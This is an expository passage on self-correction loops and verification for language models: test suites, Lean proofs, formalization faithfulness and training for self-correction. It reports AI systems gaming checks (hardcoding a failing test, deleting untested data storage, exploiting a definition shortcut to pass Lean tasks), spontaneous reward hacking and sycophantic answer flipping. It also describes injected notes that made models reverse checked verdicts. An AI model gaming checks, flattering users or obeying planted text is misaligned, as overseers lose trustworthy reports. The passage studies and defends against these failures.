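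Loops can also change an answer endlessly without improving it. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to fix bugs in 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The model received only the current program, without test results or history. It either rewrote the whole file or fixed the one bug it considered most important. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature zero, counting every round of each run.

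| Type of edit | Program at the start | Wrong programs repaired per round | Right programs broken per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bug at a time | Right | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| One bug at a time | Wrong | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Whole file | Right | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Whole file | Wrong | 10.1% | 7.3% |

In three of the four rows, the model broke correct programs at a higher rate than it repaired wrong ones. If it broke 29.3% of correct programs in every round, about 18% would stay correct through five rounds. With one-bug edits, it was also more likely to repair a program that had once been correct than one that had started out wrong, perhaps because it sometimes only had to undo its own mistake.

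Because these runs used temperature zero and no history, the loop repeats the same sequence forever once an earlier version comes back. Some cycles alternated between a right version and a wrong one, so a loop with a fixed limit would return one or the other depending on whether the limit was odd or even.

Fixing one bug at a time produced more and longer cycles than rewriting the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, while a small edit often needs another edit to compensate. Because cycles can be long, code that looks for them should compare each new version with all earlier ones.

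Both models in this experiment were small, and stronger models probably do less damage. But people commonly use prompts like this one, which asks for bugs without giving any evidence that they exist.

### Giving up right answers under challenge

A solver may also abandon a right answer because it takes the validator's objection as a sign of error. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*. They asked ten models questions from seven sets, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

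Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes were not random. Accuracy still fell because there were more right answers than wrong ones to change. GPT-4 was right 88.4% of the time at first. It then changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, and 30.3% of its wrong ones, which could have raised it by at most 3.5 points. Its accuracy therefore had to fall by at least about 5.7 points, and it fell by 6.4.

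The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the challenge, averaging 7.2 points for "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points for "I don't think so, are you sure?"

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven frontier models, replaying the same answer with and without a line of pushback to separate changes caused by the challenge from those that would have happened anyway. The models that gave way most to an opposing opinion were not generally the ones that gave way most to a bare challenge. In the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions that the model otherwise answered with certainty, so a confident first answer offers limited protection against pushback.

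The newer experiment confirms that frontier models still change their answers when challenged, but it can't show how much they have improved since 2023. Its main argument is that a flip rate means little without the control result, the wording of the challenge, and whether answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

When a critique both rejects an answer and proposes another, either part could cause the solver to change its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that experiments usually combine the two. A builder can separate their effects by sending answers known to be right back to the solver with each of three messages: a request to restate the answer, a bare statement that it is wrong, and a false critique that proposes a different answer. If the solver abandons many right answers only after the false critique, telling the validator not to propose answers may help.

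### When scores rise but quality doesn't

Drift is a particular danger for work such as essays, where quality is a matter of judgment and no answer key can reveal the drift. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, a single model scored the essay out of 10 against a written rubric, commented on it and rewrote it. Three people scored each version against the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions of the same essay.

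GPT-3.5's scores started close to the human scores and rose well above them. In the last round, the human scores fell. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or declined in the later ones.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge each version on its own, without the earlier versions and comments. Those scores stayed near the human ones, so the inflation came from judging inside the loop, not just from using a language model as the judge. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and people did see improvement in its later versions.

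Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found similar inflation in translation, mathematics and sentence writing. Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to −25. Over ten rounds of translating from Yoruba to English, the amount by which a model's score for its own work exceeded a person's score grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. The human scores did not measurably improve, although the English became more fluent by an automatic measure.

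One of the Yoruba sentences says that some four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it as saying that four rats without diabetes had developed the disease, and both GPT-4 and a person scored this translation −11. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he elaborated" but still said that the rats had developed diabetes. The person scored the revised translation −11 again, while GPT-4 gave it 0, the score for a perfect translation.

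Part of this growth may come from selection. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the old version, which can happen by luck. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without any revision. When the open model Mixtral chose the best of 32 independent translations, it overrated its choice by 18.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single translation.

Better feedback helped GPT-4 raise the mouse sentence's score from −11 to −1 in two revisions. A separate scoring model with access to a correct translation had marked the errors. A real loop has no such translation, but the result fits Kamoi and colleagues' view that the critique is the bottleneck.

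### Drift in newer loops

More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Gemma-3-4B, wrote medical notes from 250 conversations between doctors and patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the notes, and Gemma revised them. Claude accepted 26.8% of the notes with no revision and 83.2% after up to four revisions. But the notes' similarity to reference notes that Claude never saw fell from 0.536 to 0.502 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording and gives identical texts a score of 1.

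The falling overlap does not prove that the notes got worse. The validator's rubric rewards listing every clinical fact, and only 32.4% of the reference notes would pass it. After revision, the validator found 6 critical fabrications, down from 26, but slightly more cases of facts in the wrong section. The rise in acceptance therefore exaggerates the overall improvement. When GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, acceptance rose from 74.8% to 98.4% and the overlap hardly changed.

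Fatehi and colleagues also found a way to limit unwanted changes. When the small model added missing facts to one section, it sometimes damaged another, for example by copying the treatment plan into the diagnosis. Telling the model to preserve the good sections did not work well enough, so the researchers had the code replace only the sections that the validator had criticized.

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows drift more clearly. Over 11 rounds of revision, the share of arguments classified as appropriate rose by at least 24 percentage points, but the text became less fluent and lost some of the writer's intent.

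Loops that revise a prompt instead of an answer can drift too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

But loops do not always drift. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. At temperature zero, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth almost none. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took no part in the revising, compared versions of ten abstracts. It preferred the last version every time and found no loss of meaning, though people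 might have disagreed. The text may have stabilized partly because GPT-5.5 was not revising to raise a validator's score.

### Hiding earlier rounds from the validator

The essay experiment suggests giving the validator one version at a time. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason to do so. The researchers had eight models score 20 fixed texts out of 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

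The earlier score lowered the new one for seven of the eight models, although the text was the same. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. In a follow-up test, neither a request to reason step by step nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect on scores.

This bias makes the validator too harsh, whereas GPT-3.5 was too generous with its own essays. Hiding the history from the validator guards against both errors. The validator then can't check whether the solver addressed the last critique, but a separate call can do that without giving a score.

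### Trying stopping rules on the logs

A builder can test a stopping rule on saved logs before using it. The table below applies five rules to the four made-up logs. For the summary, suppose that the five revisions changed 18%, 9%, 6%, 1.5% and 1% of the text, and that the six versions received average reader scores of 6.1, 7.0, 7.1, 6.7, 6.3 and 6.2, with each reader seeing only one version. The last column gives the readers' score for the version each rule returns.

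| Rule | Early gain | Same wrong answer | Switching | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after three revisions and return the last version | 73 | 63 | 73 | 6.7 |
| Stop when any earlier answer returns, or when text changes by less than 2% twice in a row | 73 | 63 | 73 | 6.2 |
| Make five revisions and return the version the validator scored highest | 73 | 63 | 83 | 6.2 |
| Undo the first revision that lowers the validator's score, then stop | 73 | 63 | 73 | 6.2 |
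| Stop when a calculator confirms the answer, or when readers' scores fall | 73 | No answer | 73 | 7.1 |

**A fixed limit** is simple and caps the compute used, but it succeeds on the switching log only by luck, because a limit of two or four revisions would have returned the wrong answer, 83. The best limit depends on the loop, so a builder should measure what each extra round adds. If the fourth round of a pilot takes 300 revisions and adds three right answers overall, that is 100 revisions per added right answer, and the compute might be better used to generate fresh answers.

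A limit can also be too low. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by AI agents working in browsers and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them, about half, without help and often within a few steps. Stopping at the first sign of trouble would have prevented those recoveries. However, an agent sees the results of its actions, which gives it new evidence that a self-refinement loop lacks.

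**Stopping on a repeat** saves the most work on the stuck log, where the loop runs one revision instead of five. A repeat doesn't show that the answer is right, so the log should record "repeated" as the reason for stopping, not "accepted". With random sampling, the solver might still change its answer on the next attempt, so a builder could wait for a second repeat. The 2% rule for text is close to one that Wu, Xu and colleagues propose, which also requires the word count to change by less than 3%. On the drift log, the 2% rule stops the loop only after the summary has lost most of its early gain.

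**Keeping the best version** protects a good answer from later damage only if the scores are sound. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a loop rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the program recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Those 3s happened to have a lower average error against the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings did (0.92 instead of 0.96), so the loop kept the broken version as its best. Rescoring the leading versions in fresh conversations would remove some lucky scores, but not a bias that affects every judgment.

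**Rolling back** restores the previous version when a revision scores worse. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) tested this in *CyberCorrect*, using GPT-4 on 440 reasoning problems, most with planted errors. Their loop allowed up to three revisions. It rolled back if its own error score rose by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped if the score barely changed or the answer matched the one from two rounds before. Accuracy was 79.8%, versus 77.1% without rollback and 76.7% without the stopping rules. The gain from rollback was about 12 problems, so the evidence that it helps is modest.

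Rollback does nothing on the drift log, because the validator's score never falls. It can also undo a useful change that makes a program worse for one round, such as a reorganization that needs a second edit to finish. A loop that continues after a rollback needs a different prompt or some randomness, or the solver may repeat the bad revision. A saved log can't show what the solver would have written from the restored version, so a builder has to run the loop to test whether continuing after a rollback helps.

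**Checking against outside evidence** works on all four logs, but only because the example assumes that the calculator and the readers are right. It also takes the most effort of any rule when the evidence comes from people. For prompts, Wahi uses a version that takes less effort. It sets aside some test cases and warns if the score rises on the cases the loop uses but not on the others.

A builder can take 50 finished summaries and ask readers to compare only two versions of each, the one after the first revision and the final one, without saying which is which. If readers prefer the earlier version in 33 of the 50 pairs, the builder should lower the revision limit, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

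## Using tests and formal proofs as the check

An external check, such as running a program or mechanically checking a proof, uses a different method from the solver's, so it doesn't necessarily have the same errors. In the earlier example, the solver and validator both listed only 11 of a formula's 16 remainders. A short program that tried the first hundred values of n would have found at least one they missed.

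### Sound and partial checks

An external check is sound if it never passes an answer that breaks the stated condition. The programs that checked GPT-4's plans and graph colorings were sound. For mathematics, the best-known sound check is Lean, a programming language in which people and models write proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

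A check is partial if it covers only some of the ways an answer could break the condition. A test suite is partial because it runs a program only on chosen inputs, so it can't rule out errors on other inputs.

The difference matters most in long searches. If the solver keeps trying, a validator that passes even a small share of wrong answers will probably accept one eventually, while a sound check never will. But soundness guarantees only that an accepted answer meets the stated condition, and a sound check can still reject good work. For example, Lean rejects a proof that skips a routine step, even if any mathematician would accept it.

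Soundness also depends on the checker's own code. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the bug one hour after it was reported. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any statement. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit different bugs in both checkers. The false proof required a deliberate attack, so it gives little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs, but it is a reason to run a second checker when a loop rewards the solver for getting past the first.

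### How a program passes its tests and is still wrong

Suppose the bakery wants a program that works out how many boxes of 12 an order needs. The solver's program divides the number of rolls by 12 and rounds down. The test suite contains orders of 12, 24 and 168 rolls, and the program correctly returns 1, 2 and 14 boxes. But an order of 95 rolls needs 8 boxes, and the program returns 7. The tests missed this error because they all used multiples of 12, the only orders for which rounding down works.

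Adding the order of 95 to the test suite exposes the bug, but a solver that sees the failed test could pass it by adding a line that returns 8 whenever the order is 95. A better test checks, for any order, that the boxes can hold all the rolls and that one fewer would not be enough. Code can run this test on thousands of random orders without anyone working out the answers in advance.

Random tests still miss rare errors. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, it will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

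Code can pass its tests and still fail a requirement that the tests don't cover. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that sped up a database sixfold. The new version passed the tests but was useless because it no longer stored the data. A test that writes a record and immediately reads it back can pass even if the record exists only in memory. To catch this failure, the suite would have to restart the database before reading the record. When a loop rewards speed, removing slow work that no test covers is an easy way to raise the score.

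To find out how many accepted programs are wrong, a builder can run further tests that the solver never sees, much as Stroebl and colleagues did with their more thorough set. If 9 of 60 accepted programs fail the hidden tests, at least 15% of the 60 are wrong, and the true share may be higher because the hidden tests can also miss errors. Once the builder adds the failed tests to the loop, they need new hidden tests for the next measurement.

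A formal proof can cover every input. Lorica gives the example of lean-zip, compression software written in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change, so the project could reject any change that lost data. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, though some other libraries were faster than both.

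The proved property would not be enough by itself. A program that copied every file unchanged would also return the original each time, and it would run very fast. The loop therefore also has to measure the size of the compressed files.

### From the question to the reported answer

A proof checker needs a statement in its own formal language, but users ask questions in ordinary language. Huang and Deng (2026) study systems that translate between the two in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, where "solver" means a logic program, not a language model. They divide such a system into three steps. Formalization turns the question into a formal statement. Decision settles that statement and produces a certificate, such as a proof, that a separate program can check. Narration turns the verdict into the answer the user reads.

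| Step | How it can go wrong | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | The formal statement differs in meaning from the question | A person or a model that reads both |
| Decision | The proof has a faulty step | A proof checker |
| Narration | The reported answer contradicts or exceeds what the proof established | Code that compares the answer with the verdict, or prints the verdict itself |

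A language model usually does the first and last steps, and the certificate covers only the middle one.

### When the formal statement means something else

Even a two-line theorem statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm in a loop, because no solver can prove a false statement and the loop returns no answer.

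Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum, meaning that some single point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If the translation reverses the order of "some" and "every", the theorem becomes the statement that for every point, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

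An impossible assumption also makes a statement easy to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), which tests whether models translate mathematics into Lean faithfully, including steps that are wrong. One wrong step is that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 5 × 9 = 45). A translation model called Kimina kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

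Familiar symbols can also mislead readers. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists several that have a different meaning in Lean. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0. If the bakery packs 168 rolls and takes orders for 200, Lean can prove that 168 − 200 = 0, which hides the shortage of 32 rolls.

These errors are common. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translation on 227 statements from university textbooks. Tolmach and Klaus report that one agent's translations compiled (Lean could read them as valid code) 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. If both figures are shares of the same statements, about a third of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

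The share of unfaithful statements can be even higher among those that a solver proves. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 formal statements are faithful, and that the solver proves 20% of those and 80% of the other 100, which translation errors made easier. That gives 180 proofs of faithful statements and 80 proofs of unfaithful ones. Lean correctly accepts all 260, but 31% of them prove the wrong statement.

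A solver may also change a statement or definition to get a proof accepted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this behavior on 303 logic problems. According to Huang and Deng's summary, however, these models tended to report failure rather than force an unfaithful proof, even when prompts encouraged them to force one. How often solvers cheat therefore seems to depend on the model and the setup.

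The loop can keep the solver from changing the statement it has to prove by storing that statement where the solver can't edit it. Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, takes the statement from a separate trusted file and confirms that the solver proved exactly that statement. Its settings, documented on Reservoir, also list the axioms a proof may use, so the solver can't assume the result as an axiom.

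A proof about software is usually a proof about a formal model of it, so the model must also be checked against the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude wrote essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such formal models, when written by frontier language models, scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. One check that takes little effort is to run the formal model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

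### Checking the match

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) argues that no program can prove that a formal statement matches a question. To compare the two, the program would need a formal version of the question. Someone would then have to decide whether that version matched the question, which is the original problem again. The process can end only when a person judges that a formal statement has the intended meaning.

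This argument rules out a proof of the match, but not evidence for it. A person who reads the statement can also misjudge the match, and a builder can measure how often a model does, as with any other validator. But a model's verdict is harder to inspect because, as *SemantEq* (2026) points out, it comes with no proof that anyone can check.

A theorem's statement is much shorter to read than its full proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The Lean proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statement files contained 218 definitions that were not from Lean's mathematics library, which many experts have examined. Checking one of these statements requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean. OpenAI's files recorded the review status as "agent-reviewed".

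One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Connes in the theory of groups, was still in dispute four weeks later. A critic argued that the groups in the counterexample did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they found that the formal statement includes that condition with its standard definition. If they are right, Lean's check confirms that the groups meet the condition, and it doesn't matter how the model built them. The only remaining step is to check that the formal definitions match the conjecture.

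Reviewers can use their list of common mismatches as a guide. It includes misplaced quantifiers (words like "some" and "every"), easier statements substituted for the intended ones, custom definitions, and claims about a narrower class of objects than the question asks about. Careful projects make these errors too. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, one bound used a constant that could differ from packing to packing, although the intended claim required the same constant for all of them.

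A model can do some of this reading if its instructions are specific. *AIProver* (2026) prompts the model to go through the original theorem clause by clause and name the part of the formal statement that expresses each one. The model then looks for anything in the formal statement that is not in the original. *Magenta* (2026) tells the judge not to solve the problem or correct the answer. If the solver claims that 63 rolls are left, the formal statement must also use 63, so that the proof attempt tests the solver's real answer.

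Formal tools can directly expose some mismatches between a formal statement and the original question. For example, if a theorem assumes a natural number x with 3^x = 5, Lean can prove that its assumptions are contradictory, which makes the theorem vacuous. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and formalize it again, then use a formal tool to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A disagreement helps locate the error, but agreement is weaker evidence because the model may misread the question the same way twice.

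### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with proofs checked in Lean. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names positions for three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition.

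Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero. Both companies' papers give a method with this running time:

2^O(n × log log n/√(log n))

The O hides a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any fixed δ, and the hypothesis is false.

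Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compiles reports from the companies' papers and the journal Science on how the proof was checked. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. AI models, rather than a mechanical check, also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. According to Anthropic's notes, no machine checks whether the statement file matches the paper, and the file is short so that readers can compare the two.

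OpenAI did not name anyone who had compared its Lean statement with its paper, and the two differ. The Lean proof covers a slightly slower method, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The fraction still shrinks to zero, so the proof refutes the hypothesis, but only the written argument supports the paper's faster running time. Science reported that OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi to examine the work. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it.

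Another instance of the same model can catch a slip, but it may well repeat a misreading that comes from the model's training. Here, the hypothesis is short and has a standard definition, and two companies produced separate formal statements of it. A translation error that produced a false disproof would have had to occur in both statements, which is reassuring, although frontier models from different companies share many errors.

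Outside readers found a gap between the Lean proofs and the papers. Both proofs measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher who uses Claude, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the step from one to the other was informal. In November he reported more Lean checks that close the gap for both results, though some connecting steps are still in prose. Kallel and El Louadi's list includes this kind of mismatch, because a claim about running time depends on how the formal statement defines a computer.

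### Reporting the checked result

Huang and Deng used small logic puzzles to test the last step, in which a model reports a verdict that has already been checked. A logic program decided whether each formula could be true, and a separate check confirmed the verdict. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters then reported it. With no attack, they were almost always right, and only Llama-3.1-8B reversed any verdicts (4 in 240 cases).

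The researchers then planted misleading text beside the verdict or inside the formula. One note claimed that the result came from an outdated version and that the opposite was true. With this text present, the models reported the opposite conclusion in 61% of cases, ranging from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. In more than half of these failures, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then contradicted it in its conclusion, so a program that only searched the reply for the correct verdict would have missed them.

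A prompt that warned the models not to trust the formula or the notes lowered the rate to 14%. When the researchers wrote a note to defeat that warning, the rate rose again, to 43%. These were small models and artificial attacks, so the rates don't predict what a frontier model would do. But with any model, if the answer follows directly from the verdict, code can print it instead of the model. In the bakery problem, the code would print the calculator's 73, and the model would write only the explanation.

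Research papers are harder to check this way because a formal proof may cover only some of a paper's claims. Xena counts about 290 results with Lean code among the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture by Lech, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

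A proof checker also doesn't check the written argument that accompanies a formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem is still proved, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse a step from it needs a separate check of the text, such as OSVerify's search for errors.

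A loop that returns proofs should show the formal statement next to the answer and mark which claims the proof covers. If it also returns an explanation, it should label the explanation separately.

### Separate jobs for the reviewer and the proof checker

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, built a loop that checks meaning and logic separately. A solver writes a Lean proof and can consult a library of facts and earlier lemmas. A second model, the reviewer, compares the finished work with the original problem and looks for misunderstandings, omitted cases and attempts to cheat. A tool called Comparator tests whether the proof establishes the trusted formal statement. The loop accepts the work only if it passes both checks. Otherwise, the solver tries again using the reviewer's findings and Comparator's error messages.

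The reviewer can't edit the work, and it doesn't see the solver's conversation or hidden reasoning. The solver can run Comparator while working, but it can't accept its own answer.

For physics problems, the system also has to write the formal statement. One model lists the physical laws, the given values and the claim to prove, then translates them into Lean. A reviewer rejects a translation that leaves out a law or a value from a figure, assumes the answer, or is true regardless of the physics. Once the statement passes, the system freezes it, so the solver can fill in the proof but can't weaken the statement to make the proof easier. If someone finds an error in the statement's meaning, it goes back for redrafting.

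With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system solved 251 of 304 problems on Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, compared with an official score of 112 for GPT-5.6. It also solved all 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam competition. However, the difference on Lean-Eval combines the effects of the reviewer, the extra rounds and the library of lemmas. The mathematics benchmarks also supply trusted formal statements, so they don't test whether the reviewer can catch a mistranslated question.

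A builder can test the reviewer separately by having it judge a sample of the system's own translations that an expert has marked as faithful or unfaithful. If the sample has too few unfaithful translations, the builder can create more by deleting an assumption, reversing "some" and "every", or changing a real number to a natural one. Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the builder should report the two results separately. The reviewer's false acceptance rate on the real translations matters most, because Lean will then prove any provable statement the reviewer accepts, even an unfaithful one.

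## Training models to check and correct

Prompting a model to correct its mistakes gives it no practice at recognizing them. Tsui found that ordinary training examples almost never show a writer correcting a mistake, so they rarely help. A model told to revise may therefore change answers largely regardless of whether they are wrong. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave 500 competition problems to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then told it that each solution might contain an error. It corrected 23 of its 237 wrong answers but made 79 of its 263 right answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

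### Why imitating corrections isn't enough

One remedy is to train the model to imitate successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried this in two ways, using only answers that the model had written. STaR keeps the examples in which the model revised a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT constructs such examples by placing a right answer after a wrong answer to the same problem. They also tried each method with extra examples in which both answers were right. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

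| Method | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 |
| No training, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 16 | 21 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 27 | 98 |
| STaR with extra examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 13 | 11 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pair-SFT with extra examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
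| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 |

STaR's examples always showed a wrong answer becoming right, and the trained model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before training. The extra examples reduced these errors but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, the extra examples stopped the model from correcting any wrong answers.

Many of the trained models' revisions were cosmetic, and some changed nothing. Imitation trains a model to match the recorded text, and a revision usually repeats much of the original answer, so a model can probably do well in training by copying it.

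The recorded mistakes also stop matching the ones the model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting the answers it now wrote. The same happened with code. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but revising its own programs now lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Before training, revision had raised it by 3.0 points.

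### SCoRe and the reward for improvement

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model therefore practises on the mistakes it currently makes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, the model learned to write a good first answer and repeat it. On the training problems, this received as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

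Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive by training in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, with a penalty if its first answers move away from those of the original model. It can't gain much by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus equal to a constant α times the change in correctness between them.

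Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is 2. The reward for the second answer is then 3 if it corrects a mistake, 1 if it stays right, 0 if it stays wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The total reward over both answers is 3 for a corrected mistake but only 2 for two right answers, which might encourage the model to make deliberate mistakes in its first answer. There is no sign that this happened, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

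Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. This 15.6-point difference amounts to 78 problems, 72 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 6 from correcting more wrong answers. Better prompts had already removed most of the loss without training. Reinforcement learning on single answers gave the best single-answer accuracy, 61.8%, and answering then revising with SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher.

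Revising answers with SCoRe before voting worked better than voting alone with the same number of answers. With 32 answers per problem, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 answers and revised each once, voting over the revised answers raised it by 10.5 points. But SCoRe trained models to make only one revision, and those models are now old.

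### Checking by solving the problem again

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to alternate between solving and checking within a single reply, stopping when an answer passed the check. The training examples contained each model's own wrong answers, each followed by a check that caught the mistake, and then a right answer. The models learned to imitate the checks and the right answers, but not the mistakes.

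When Ma and colleagues asked existing models to write these checks, the models tended to solve the problem again and compare the results, even when told not to. In the bakery problem, a model that solves the problem again may repeat the error 14 × 12 = 158 and approve 63. A different check would work backwards from the answer. If 63 rolls are left and the bakery sold 95, it started with 158, which is not a multiple of 12 and so can't fill whole boxes.

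Ma and colleagues compared checks that solve the problem again with checks that don't. The last column shows how much an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

| Model and type of check | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, re-solving | 87.3% | 33.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no re-solving | 77.3% | 21.8% | 3.5 |
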